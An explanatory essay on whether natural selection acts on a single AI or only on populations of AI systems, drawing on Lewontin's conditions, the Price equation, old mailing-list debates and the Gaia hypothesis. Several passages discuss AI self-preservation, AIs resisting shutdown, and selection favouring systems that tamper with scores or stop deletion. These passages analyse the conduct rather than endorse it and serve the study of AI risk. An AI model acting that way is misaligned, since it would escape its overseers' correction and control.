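# Does natural selection act on a single AI, or only on populations of AI systems?

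## What natural selection needs before it can act

Some writers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a desire for survival and power, because natural selection produces such desires in the creatures it shapes. Others answer that natural selection acts on populations, so the reasoning fails if there is only one AI.

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned that if developers program very capable systems incorrectly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". A common reply, for which the paper cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that AI does not come out of natural selection and so has no reason to share an animal's drives. A narrower objection is that software could evolve, but a single AI system is not enough for natural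 selection to act.

Instrumental convergence is a separate argument that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. It does not depend on evolution, so a lone AI might seek to survive even if natural selection never acted on it. Whether selection gives a further reason to expect such drives depends on what selection requires. The answer is also relevant to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

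### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences between its members affect how many successors each leaves. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, gives the three usual minimal requirements. Individuals in a population must differ from one another, different kinds of individual must survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness must be heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

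The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample to the last requirement, that fitness be heritable. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, but height gives no advantage in the next generation. Selection has still raised average height, although fitness was not inherited. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) points out that Lewontin's own later wording requires only that the varying trait be heritable. "Lewontin's conditions" now usually means this later version, which requires variation, heredity, and differences in fitness that depend on the variation.

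Lewontin deliberately kept his list of conditions short. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. But he did require reproduction and heredity. In the account of life's origin that he reviewed, the first complex organic molecules did not serve as templates for more of their kind, so he concluded that natural selection could not yet occur.

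Natural selection could occur among RNA molecules in a test tube. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which a mutant RNA and the original type both doubled every 1.0 minutes under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took only 2.0. The variation between the two types affected fitness only when the chemical was present.

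A population can meet these conditions without evolving anything complex. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that complex adaptations also require several other things: high-fidelity heredity over long periods, a persistent link between trait and reproduction, frequent births of a large part of the population, and many repetitions of this process. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A commenter on the essay objected that a simple change can matter a great deal without such a history. If one self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop, the commenter argued, a single step of selection is enough to cause a disaster. The objection seems right, so the amount of selection an argument about AI has to assume depends on how complex the feared trait is.

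### The same terms for software

A population of AIs is a set of systems that exist together and can each leave successors, so one kind can become more common relative to another. A lone AI is one system with no rivals of its kind and no independently acting copies. A lineage is a chain of versions in which someone, possibly the AI itself, makes each version from the one before.

Fitness is the number of successors or copies a thing leaves, compared with its rivals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proposes a model in which fitness is the amount of computing resource that people allocate to a program's descendants. Counting offspring can mislead when generations differ in length. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the first type grows by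 a factor of 2 per day and the second by about 1.41. Because developers replace AI systems at irregular intervals, the rate of copying over time is a safer measure of their fitness.

Heredity means that a successor resembles its predecessor more than it resembles an arbitrary member of the population. No fixed degree of likeness is necessary. A copy of a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) meets this standard almost perfectly, while a new model trained from scratch with a few ideas from the old one may barely meet it. Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow improvements from one another's systems, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. A thousand identical copies, however, contain no variation for selection to act on.

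### Drift, learning and design

Several other processes change AI systems and can look like selection. If a fire destroys a data centre that happens to host mostly cautious systems, the surviving systems and their copies will be bolder on average, even though boldness did not help them survive. Biologists call this random drift. Godfrey-Smith counts a change as selection only if differences in the trait are partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. He rejects a more statistical definition of drift as any departure from the expected number of offspring, because an expected result can also come about by accident.

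The same test identifies traits that spread only because they occur alongside a selected trait. If customers copy the systems that write the best code, and those systems also happen to flatter their users, flattery will spread even though the selection was only for coding skill.

Survival without reproduction is a borderline case of natural selection. If a company shuts down half of its models and nobody copies the rest, the average traits of the group change because of which models remain. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as a fragment of natural selection that does not deserve the name by itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about stars. A long-lived star is more likely to be visible tonight, but it does not pass its longevity to other stars, so mechanisms for burning longer never accumulate.

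Learning changes an individual during its own existence. An AI that adjusts its weights in response to errors has learned, whether or not it leaves a successor. What an animal learns does not enter its genes, whereas a developer who copies an AI's trained weights also copies what it learned. Selection could then act on learned traits, but only where systems that learned different things leave different numbers of copies.

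Design is deliberately changing a system with a result in mind, and self-modification is design that an AI carries out on its own code, weights or goals. Designed systems can still undergo selection. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he draws no theoretical line between natural and artificial selection. He allows that selection may explain less when variation is already biased toward useful changes. In Yudkowsky's comparison with companies, it explains much less, because people use intelligence to devise a company's complicated features, and whether the company went bankrupt adds only a few bits of information to the explanation.

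### The Price equation

A formula that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the work of selection from everything else. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a measured trait, such as how strongly an AI resists shutdown on a scale from 0 to 1. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from one round to the next. Fitness, w, is here the number of successors a member leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of the products wz minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when members with high trait values tend to leave more successors. E is an average over all members. For a single member, Δz is the average trait value among its successors minus its own trait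 value.

The derivation is brief. Let q be the fraction of the present population that belongs to some type, and q′ the fraction of the next population that descends from that type. Fitness connects them, since q′ = qw/w̄. If z′ is the average trait value among a type's descendants, the new population average is Σq′z′ and the old one is Σqz. Subtract the old from the new, add and subtract Σq′z, and two sums remain:

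Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum equals Cov(w, z)/w̄ and measures the change due to selection, in which types become more or less frequent while their trait values stay fixed. The second sum equals E(wΔz)/w̄ and measures the change due to descendants differing from their ancestors.

For example, suppose that of ten AIs, five have trait value 0 and leave one copy each, and five have value 1 and leave three copies each. The average trait value is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2. The average of wz is 15/10, or 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 0.25. All copies are exact, so the second term is zero and the average trait value should rise by 0.25, to 0.75. A direct count gives the same result, since fifteen of the resulting twenty AIs have value 1.

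Now suppose the copying is biased, so that one of every three copies of a value-1 system loses the trait. For those systems Δz is −1/3, and the second term is −0.25. This exactly cancels the first term, so the average stays at 0.5 even though variation, heredity and fitness differences are all present. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar example, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, as evidence that Lewontin's conditions are an approximate recipe for change and can fail when inheritance is biased.

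Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield wrote that people who use it can wrongly believe they have built a model. Frank, who thinks he was the first to call it a tautology, agrees, but replies that mathematics largely consists of writing the same thing in more revealing ways. Both points apply to AI. The equation cannot predict whether any system will come to want power, and a covariance caused by the data-centre fire would look the same in it as one caused by selection. But it does specify exactly where selection must appear if it is present.

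### A population of one

In a population with one member, that member's fitness and trait value are also the population averages, so the covariance between fitness and the trait is zero.

Selection can act even when Cov(w, z) is zero. In a large population where intermediate values of a trait do best, for example, the high and low extremes can have equally low fitness, which makes the covariance zero. The selection then shows up in the covariance between fitness and another measure, such as the trait's squared distance from the average. In a population of one, nothing varies, so the covariance is zero for every possible measure.

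The second term therefore accounts for the whole change. Since w and w̄ are equal, they cancel, leaving Δz̄ = Δz. If a lone AI has trait value 0.5 and its next version has 0.75, the average has risen by as much as it did among the ten, but selection contributed nothing. The AI may have rewritten itself in pursuit of some goal, engineers may have retrained it, or a faulty disk may have corrupted a file. All of these causes fall under the second term, which by Frank's account covers every force other than selection, including lightning.

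Training is the hardest of these to set apart from selection, because the mathematics is so close. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, both fit one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of parameters or traits, f is the slope of performance with respect to them, M rescales the step, b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits across a population. A single network has no population, so its training algorithm uses some other measure of the geometry. Although the formula covers both processes, calling the training of a single AI natural selection would stretch the term a long way, because a step of gradient descent improves one set of parameters without any system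 leaving more copies than another. In the Price equation for a population of one, that step falls entirely under the second term.

Nothing in the second term reliably promotes survival. In Harris's model, a single chain of programs, each designing the next, can have any sequence of fitness values, including one that falls to zero. Further assumptions are needed to guarantee that fitness rises.

The result also holds only while there is one AI. A lone AI that makes three independently acting copies has created a population. If the copies differ in ways that affect further copying, the covariance in the next round may not be zero.

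### Which things to count

There is a complication in the second term, and it matters for any AI that consists of many components. If a member of the population has parts, its trait value may be an average over them, and its Δz is then the change in that average. One can apply the Price equation again inside the member. For an AI labelled g, with parts labelled j, Frank's two-level version gives, in slightly simplified notation:

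w_gΔz_g = Cov(w_j, z_j) + E(w_jΔz_j)

Here w_g, the fitness of the whole, is the average fitness of its parts, and the covariance and average on the right-hand side are taken over those parts alone.

If the ten systems from the earlier example were instead ten subprograms within one AI, with the same trait values and the same numbers of copies, there would be two correct ways to describe the rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If we count AIs, the population has one member, so the covariance is zero and the whole rise is in the second term. If we count subprograms, selection accounts for all of the rise.

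Selection can act among the parts of a machine only if those parts themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. The small bodies at the base of the cilia in single-celled organisms replicate inside the cell, but Lewontin found no evidence that different variants replicate at different rates. He therefore placed any selective effect of their variation at the level of the whole organism. He had better evidence for selection within the cell in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle displaces the normal kind. A mould with only the mutant particle dies, so selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among moulds works against it.

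David Hull's term "interactor" helps identify the level at which selection acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A subprogram could qualify if other code copies or discards it according to how well it performs, but a line of code that is always copied or discarded with the rest of the system could not.

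The question of whether selection acts on "an AI" thus covers four cases. A lone AI may continue as one system. Successive versions may replace one another, with only one existing at a time. Parts within one AI may leave different numbers of copies. Many AIs may exist side by side, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that all of Lewontin's conditions hold in this case.

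## The early argument that a lone AI does not evolve

People were arguing in the 1990s about whether a single AI could evolve. Much of the debate took place on Extropians, an email list for transhumanists, who hoped technology would let people overcome the limits of human biology. Many of them expected a "singularity", a period of very rapid change that would begin once there were minds smarter than ours. The list's members included the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a "seed AI", an AI that improves its own design.

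### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 1998

In early September, Yudkowsky (1998) explained in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* why he thought human history was a poor guide to a seed AI. Evolution improved human beings, so one thing, "B", optimised another, "A". A seed AI optimises itself, so "C" optimises "C". He thought the difference would remain even if people took control of their own genetics, because A and B would then be optimising each other.

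Two days later, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and replied to Hanson's answer in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson had written that selection would act on AIs just as it had on humans. AIs would have something like genes, which would code for their structure, and structures that reproduced more would become more common in later AIs. He allowed that this evolution might be "Lamarckian". The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life, and an AI that passes on what it has learned would fit that description. Hanson's other example was human culture, which he thought could enhance itself as much as any machine because adults can choose to change what they teach the young.

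Yudkowsky objected that if "Lamarckian evolution" can describe a single entity, it covers every form of improvement. By that definition, a student who learns algebra would be evolving, and so would a shop that moves its till closer to the door. He added that an AI that neither reproduces nor mutates randomly "is not undergoing evolution as we know it".

Selection requires only the first part of that condition, a population, because variation need not be random. Selection could still act on a population of AIs that redesigned themselves deliberately, but not on a lone AI that changed at random.

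Hanson, however, wrote about AIs in the plural, and about some structures reproducing more than others. Yudkowsky's reply is correct about a machine that improves itself alone, but it doesn't refute Hanson's claim about many machines. It does count against his example of culture, because a change in what one culture teaches involves selection only if some cultures, or some of the ideas within them, spread more than others.

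### Leitl's digital ecology

Eugene Leitl, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, imagined the future as a digital ecology rather than a single mind. Programs ranging from simple self-copiers to godlike intelligences would compete for hardware, and population pressure would drive the whole system to expand. In his reply, Yudkowsky tried to list both sides' assumptions. By his account, Leitl assumed that many entities would have conflicting goals and that some would try to destroy or consume others. Leitl also assumed that evolution was usually the best way to make something robust, and that intelligent design was always fragile because one faulty part could bring down the whole.

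Yudkowsky, by contrast, believed at the time that morality was objective and that sufficiently intelligent minds would all arrive at the same goals, leaving them nothing to compete over. He agreed that human designs were fragile, but he blamed this on human slowness and our inability to attend to many things at once, limitations he did not expect a superintelligence to have.

He also doubted that evolution was compatible with a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Leitl replied, "The worse for the singletons". Yudkowsky then argued that selection might have no variation to act on even if there were several superintelligences. If one way of obtaining computing power is far better than all the others, every superintelligence will choose it, whether that means expanding at the speed of light or diving into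 a black hole. In terms of the Price equation, they would all behave the same way, so the covariance of fitness with behaviour would be zero.

This argument is weaker than the one about a lone AI because it depends on every advanced mind wanting the same things. According to the orthogonality thesis, advanced minds would not necessarily share goals, and if they don't, intelligence alone gives them no reason to stop competing.

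Hanson had already questioned this kind of convergence. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, had suggested that each star system might have only one superintelligence, and that all of them might conclude that star travel was uneconomical. Hanson (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, replied that we should expect diversity unless some process pushes minds toward conformity, especially when the claim is about motives across the entire visible universe. He thought Clemmensen had described a possibility but had not made it plausible.

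A little diversity can be enough for selection to have large effects. In a comment under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a reader gave the example of Hanson's space colonisers, who "burn the cosmic commons". Selection might not make these colonisers more complex, but it could ensure that one type eventually dominates the frontier, even if that type was very rare at the start. This lets us predict something about posthuman behaviour without knowing much about posthuman minds. The colonists at the frontier will tend to be whichever type spreads fastest, regardless of what most of their ancestors wanted. This reasoning only works if there are several types of coloniser and they pass on their differences.

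Leitl also thought a singleton would be internally unstable. He wrote that humanity had not become identical Eliezers, and he saw no reason for a virtual ecology to become uniform either. If somebody built a civilisation of clones, a part of one clone might change by chance and spread through the rest "like a brush fire".

Yudkowsky interpreted this as the claim that, in a large enough system, errors will eventually produce a voracious subprocess, so the system will need internal defences. He answered that these defences would require few resources. The complexity of the worst accidental attacker increases only with the logarithm of computing power, so the defence needed to stop it increases just as slowly. For example, finding one particular 100-bit pattern by blind guessing takes about 10³⁰ attempts, and doubling the number of attempts only lengthens the pattern that can be found by one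 bit.

That estimate applies to a single lucky accident. Selection can do better than chance, because later changes can build on a fragment that survives long enough to leave varying copies. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires defences that find rogue fragments before they multiply. He also excluded deliberate attacks, which he did not expect.

### Selfishness as a product of selection

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argues that selfishness does not come with intelligence. If it did, even an AI that never evolves might turn out to be selfish. Yudkowsky wrote this book-length document for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

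By selfishness he means any system of goals centred on the one who has it. Selection has acted mainly on individuals ever since living things were competing chemical blobs. In his account, organisms are kind to their children, relatives and trading partners because the pressures on the individual spill over onto others. As a result, people's goals share a structure written in terms of a variable "I", which each person fills in with a different name.

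An AI that nobody bred in this way would still have a model of itself. It would notice its own components and improve them when doing so served its goals, but it could find them useful without valuing them for their own sake. Yudkowsky compares this to his computer, which helps him achieve many of his goals without being one of them. He suggests that a young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare would not know what the question referred to, and that an older one would understand the question but not find its welfare a persuasive reason to act.

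Yudkowsky rejects the idea that any mind capable of thinking about itself will come to value itself. He argues that if self-reference had this effect, a goal system would come to value the goal system, which is only one component of the AI. Human goals protect the whole person, he says, because the whole person is what reproduces. He concludes that a self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so the designer of a lone AI would have no natural selfishness to suppress.

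The people Yudkowsky debated also often objected that an AI would notice that some human-like behaviour was useful and build it into itself as an instinct. He uses retaliation as his test case. The human brain runs at about 200 steps per second, so people need ready-made responses and cannot work out from first principles whether to hit back. A processor that runs at two billion steps per second can work it out each time. By his estimate, an instinct would make the AI's response only 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when doing so damaged its other goals. The instinct would do more harm than good by the standards of the goals the AI already has, so it would keep retaliation as a means that it could drop when it was not useful.

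If selection on individuals made animals selfish, a lone AI lacks that cause of selfishness. But it could become self-protective in other ways that don't depend on how many AIs exist. The retaliation argument assumes an AI that understands its own goals and deliberately chooses its own design. Training could instill a self-protective habit without the AI making that choice. Language models also learn from human-written text, so they could pick up our concern for ourselves by imitation, with no selection among AIs.

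An AI can also protect itself only because doing so serves its other goals. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI breaks a toe while crossing a room. It reasons that further stress on the fracture would make it harder to cross other rooms, so it walks carefully and gets the toe repaired. This AI feels no pain and has no instinct for self-preservation, but it still looks after its body, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. The 2001 argument counts against a lone AI having a basic desire to survive, but it does not show that such an AI would let people switch it off.

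### Breeding AIs to play chess

Yudkowsky thought that even AIs evolving in a population would not necessarily want to survive and reproduce, although many discussions of evolution and AI assumed that anything that evolves will. He imagined a programmer who makes many copies of a basic AI, mutates them blindly, tests them at chess and breeds from the winners. The AIs evolve an instinct for preserving their pawns, which the opponent threatens in every game, but not for protecting their code or memory, which nothing threatens except losing.

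The same reasoning applies to reproduction. Suppose one of the AIs begins with an explicit wish to reproduce, and plays chess well because it can reproduce only by winning. The wish doesn't improve its play, so Yudkowsky expects many generations of blind mutation to replace the wish with the simpler goal of winning at chess.

Whether selection favours self-preservation thus depends on what determines which systems leave copies. In the chess example, only the score determines this. If a program could also get itself copied by tampering with the scores or stopping the programmer from deleting it, selection could favour those abilities too. Yudkowsky's example works because the programs cannot access anything outside the game.

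He thought the chess tournament could be harmful. Selection on chess alone preserves only what helps with chess. It would tend to replace general ways of thinking with ones that only work for chess, and it would remove any concern for people that the original AI had. He thought such a process might even produce a superintelligence, given enough computing power (around 10²⁵ operations per second), but probably not a Friendly one.

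Yudkowsky then considered a more favourable case, in which a mature Friendly AI organises the tournament. Suppose it runs on a hundred chips and receives a thousand faster ones. Yudkowsky thought the AI would do best to use all of the new hardware to improve itself. A supporter of evolution would instead have it make a hundred copies of itself, with ten chips each, and select the best twelve. The next hundred would consist of those twelve, the offspring of their seventy-eight possible matings, and mutated versions of the top ten. Making the copies would turn a lone AI into a population, so everything Hanson and Leitl said about competing entities would become relevant.

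Yudkowsky believed that such a population could screen itself for harmful mutations. Each AI would be competing only because it expected the tournament to produce more effective Friendly AIs, so each would want to remove any mutation that damaged Friendliness. He proposed two rounds of screening. The first would use a tenth of the available capacity and should be enough to catch every harmful mutation, while the second would use all of it. If the second caught something the first had missed, the AIs should abandon the tournament as unsafe. He expected about a thousand such warnings for every harmful mutation that got past both rounds.

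A dangerous mutation in this setting would have to pass the genetic screening, change the AI's goals in a way neither the AI nor the community could detect, and help the AI reproduce. Yudkowsky considered a build-up of such mutations "unlikely verging on the absurd". The community could also keep copies of the original AI to check for gradual changes. Humans had no such protection, since we did not start out with Friendly goals and cannot read our own source code.

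His figure of a thousand warnings assumes that harmful mutations range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, so that a stronger version of the same test will catch most of what a weaker one misses. But the screeners are all descendants of one AI and might share its blind spots. A mutation in one of those blind spots would pass both rounds without triggering a warning. Keeping the original AI for comparison would not help if it had the same blind spot.

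Yudkowsky was confident in such a community, but he still concluded that evolution is not a safe way to build AI. He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, and he thought directed evolution might work but would be substantially less safe than self-modification. These views are consistent because the self-policing community starts with a mature AI that is already Friendly and understands its own code, whereas a project that evolves its AI from scratch has no such AI to do the screening. He also considered evolution a worse engineering method than intelligent design.

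### Metzger's reply in 2004

The dispute continued in January 2004 on SL4, another mailing list about superhuman AI, in a thread titled "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence". Perry Metzger had written that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation. In his view, selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky answered with a longer list of conditions, all of which he thought necessary for noticeable selection pressure. Metzger (2004) replied to them point by point in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

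| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Limited resources, with frequent death to free them up | Many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their lifespan and still evolve. Death will probably remain frequent anyway, especially when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones. |
| Several competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates different types that compete. |
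| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough to begin with. Different experiences can be sufficient to give some entities an advantage. |
| Substantial variation in reproductive fitness | Slight advantages build up like compound interest. |
| A correlation between the characteristics and fitness | This is crucial for DNA, but probably less of an issue when entities design their descendants. |
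| Many generations | Breeders have produced astounding changes in animals in roughly six to twelve generations, as in the Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals. |

Metzger's point about experience applies to copies of an AI, which may start out identical but will diverge if they learn from different tasks.

His replies about compound interest and animal breeding are both correct, but they do not support each other. A type with a 1% advantage in each generation increases about 145-fold relative to its rivals over 500 generations, but only about 13% over twelve. Breeders get quick results by allowing only a few chosen animals to reproduce, which is much stronger selection. Neither example shows that weak selection can achieve more than a little in a few generations. Breeding for tameness also mostly reshuffles variation that the animals already have, so it does not show that a dozen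 generations could build a complex new organ.

The reply about correlation is the least convincing. Design can make descendants differ from their ancestors, but unless a trait correlates with the number of descendants, the change belongs in the second term of the Price equation and is not selection.

Yudkowsky had also argued that natural selection uses up the variation it depends on. In the earlier example of ten AIs, for instance, the five with the trait left three copies each and the other five left one each. The share with the trait would rise from 50% to 75% in the first round, then to 90%, then to about 96%. The gains shrink because a smaller share of the AIs lacks the trait each time. Metzger answered that he saw billions of species in the real world. Those species show that new variation keeps arising in nature, which is compatible with selection using up the old. Among AIs, the new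 variation could come from their designers.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that intelligence optimises vastly faster than natural selection. Metzger agreed that intelligence would guide much of future design, but he expected competition for limited resources to still determine which designs lasted. He wrote that companies, societies and investment strategies all evolve without genes, and he saw no reason for the future to be different. Both could be right about a world with many AIs, where intelligence might produce new designs quickly while competition determined which ones spread. Metzger's argument does not apply to a lone AI, because it assumes more than one competing actor.

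### Companies and encrypted machines

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2007 with *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which opens with Metzger's words. He complains that they do not specify how much selection pressure there would be. The essay ends with a list of conditions similar to the one from 2004, but they are now conditions for enough cumulative selection pressure to produce complex adaptations, rather than for a noticeable amount of pressure. The later claim is easier to defend, and it is compatible with much of what Metzger said.

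In the essay, Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because everyone benefits equally, including those who lack it. Similarly, a trait that keeps a lone AI running may be the reason that the AI still exists next year, but the trait has not spread at the expense of any alternative.

Metzger had claimed that companies evolve, and Yudkowsky replies that they inherit too little. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a new company cannot get a copy of its parent's chief executive. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. Readers of the essay objected that companies copy one another's successful ideas without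 biological reproduction, and that business plans might evolve rather than companies. Even if the argument holds for companies, it does not apply to AI systems, because anyone with access to a neural network's weights can copy them exactly.

The essay's second case is tiny machines that build copies of themselves. They are closer to AI because they could also pass on exact digital instructions. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting those instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. A copying error would then produce a broken machine rather than a slightly different one, so the population could grow very large with almost no heritable variation.

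Yudkowsky considers one way around the encryption. A faulty robot arm might build another arm with the same fault, and so pass on a change that is not in the instructions. But he expects any benefit to be tiny. If the ordinary machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds and the altered one every 999.99999 seconds, the altered type would need about a hundred million doublings to double its numbers relative to the ordinary type. Matter would run out long before then. If the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, a population that started with one machine would have as many members as there are atoms after about 266 doublings.

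This is also why Yudkowsky insisted in 2004 that evolution requires frequent death. Metzger's long-lived microbes and the bacteria in Lewontin's surplus of broth can evolve while they have room to grow. Once they fill the available space, new types can spread only if old ones die. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the Earth and then stops. The Sun might die before another generation passed, so nothing more interesting would ever evolve from the swarm.

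Some readers doubted that encryption would last. A machine that must constantly decrypt its instructions and cannot adapt to new conditions is at a disadvantage against one without these limits, so competition might lead people to build the unrestricted kind. Another reader was more worried about the software running on the machines, which could copy itself quickly and accurately through many generations. AI systems have the same weakness. Encryption guards against accidental changes, but AI developers change their systems on purpose, and an AI that can modify itself could do so too.

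### Whether there would be only one

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one AI to pull ahead of everything else were separate from his argument that a lone AI does not evolve, which does not address how many AIs there will be. In 1998 he argued that each increase in a seed AI's intelligence either makes it efficient enough to achieve the next increase or does not. Progress would therefore come in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks. He thought the history of AI already looked like this, with a few breakthroughs such as Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb.

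Hanson thought experience suggested otherwise. People try the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, even for smarter creatures. Large improvements are rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. Growth also comes from the whole world economy improving together, rather than from one creature improving itself. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy breakthroughs when nothing else had. He had made a similar point in 1996, observing that people, companies and nations can all change themselves rapidly, but that useful rapid change is much harder.

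Which of the other arguments apply depends on who was right. If Hanson was right, many AIs of similar ability would develop together, borrowing from one another and competing, and selection could act among them. If Yudkowsky was right, the first AI to get past the last major bottleneck might outgrow its rivals before more than a few rounds of selection had taken place.

Yudkowsky also thought it implausible that people would have enough computing power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before they had enough to build one that could enhance itself. This is a prediction about computing, and the theory of natural selection neither supports nor contradicts it. Even if it were certain, it would show only that the first self-improving AI would not come from an evolving population. That AI could still copy itself, and other people could build their own. To keep selection from starting, something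 would have to prevent both or control the results, a task that Bostrom considered for a singleton in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

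## One AI that is replaced by its own successors

Suppose nobody builds a rival to the first self-improving AI, and it never runs two independent copies of itself. It may still replace itself with new versions, so that many AIs exist over the years, but only one at a time. Biologists have argued for more than forty years about whether selection can act in a case like this, using the Earth as their example.

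### A planet without rivals

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps the planet fit for life. This sounds like an adaptation, and biologists normally explain adaptations by natural selection. In a 1981 review that *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes, the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle wrote that for natural selection to explain Gaia, organisms that help to maintain it would have to leave more offspring than those that do not.

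Critics of the Gaia hypothesis did not see how organisms could evolve to regulate the planet. An organism that uses resources to improve the air for everyone will lose out to others that breathe the same air without contributing. Selection among whole planets seemed no more promising. Lenton (2025) recounts in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* the critics' point that natural selection cannot work on "a population of one biosphere". Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that the hypothesis would need a "Universe full of dead planets" (quoted in *Gaia as Solaris*, 2022), which would be the failures left behind by selection. The Earth also has no daughter planets to inherit its ability to regulate itself.

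Some of this regulation may not need selection. Oxygen, for example, is a waste product of photosynthesis, and in models, feedback between such a gas and the growth of the organisms that affect it can explain the gas's long-term stability. A lone AI could likewise have stable habits that did not come from selection.

### Survival instead of offspring

Doolittle has since come to accept a Darwinian view of Gaia. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he accepts that the Earth fails Lewontin's conditions and proposes changing them. Differential persistence would count alongside differential reproduction, so a thing could be fitter because it lasts longer. A thing's resemblance to its earlier self would count as heredity.

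Doolittle also answers the objection about rivals. All known life descends from one ancestor, which must have lived among other cells whose descendants have all died out. Life on Earth is therefore the survivor of a population, though it is now alone. He compares this to a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a growing culture of cells at a constant density. The cells in it are always competing to be the ancestor of all later cells. A clone whose members prefer different temperatures may do badly while the temperature is steady but outlast the other clones when it fluctuates.

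This reply doesn't require reproduction of the whole, or heredity between parent and offspring, but it still requires a population of competitors. If competitors that survive have a fitness of 1 and those that die have a fitness of 0, the covariance in the Price equation can be positive. Godfrey-Smith would not call this natural selection, but *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* suggests it can count as properly Darwinian because the survivors differ from the dead in ways that correlate with survival.

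Lenton argues that survival alone does not explain why a biosphere would tend to acquire persistent features, the same problem Yudkowsky saw with stars. Selection also has to stop when the candidates run out. If a thousand planets cannot reproduce and half of them die in each round, about one is left after ten rounds.

Still, Doolittle's point about ancestry matters for AI. If one AI outlasts many competitors, it may keep whatever traits helped it do so. Selection would no longer act on it, but we could not conclude that selection had never shaped it just because it was now alone.

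### One trial after another

Another reply is that selection can act on a single system that has never had rivals. In the late 1940s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that kept changing its own configuration until it reached a stable one. Stable configurations last longer than unstable ones, so a single system can find stability through a series of trials. Lenton and others call this sequential selection.

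Whether a system becomes more stable through repeated failures depends on memory. If each failure wipes out every trace of the previous configuration, the system finds some stable state each time, but later states are no more stable on average than earlier ones. In that case, *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) treats the stability we see as a kind of observer effect, since people could only have evolved during a long stable period. But if part of the old configuration carries over, complex systems tend to become more stable. Lenton illustrates this with a gas molecule that wanders through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. It will probably end up in the largest box, because that box has the most places to be and is the hardest to leave by accident.

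Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, states the idea as three conditions modelled on Lewontin's. A system's features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and a state must last about as long as the states shortly before it. A population under natural selection meets these conditions, and a single object can meet them too.

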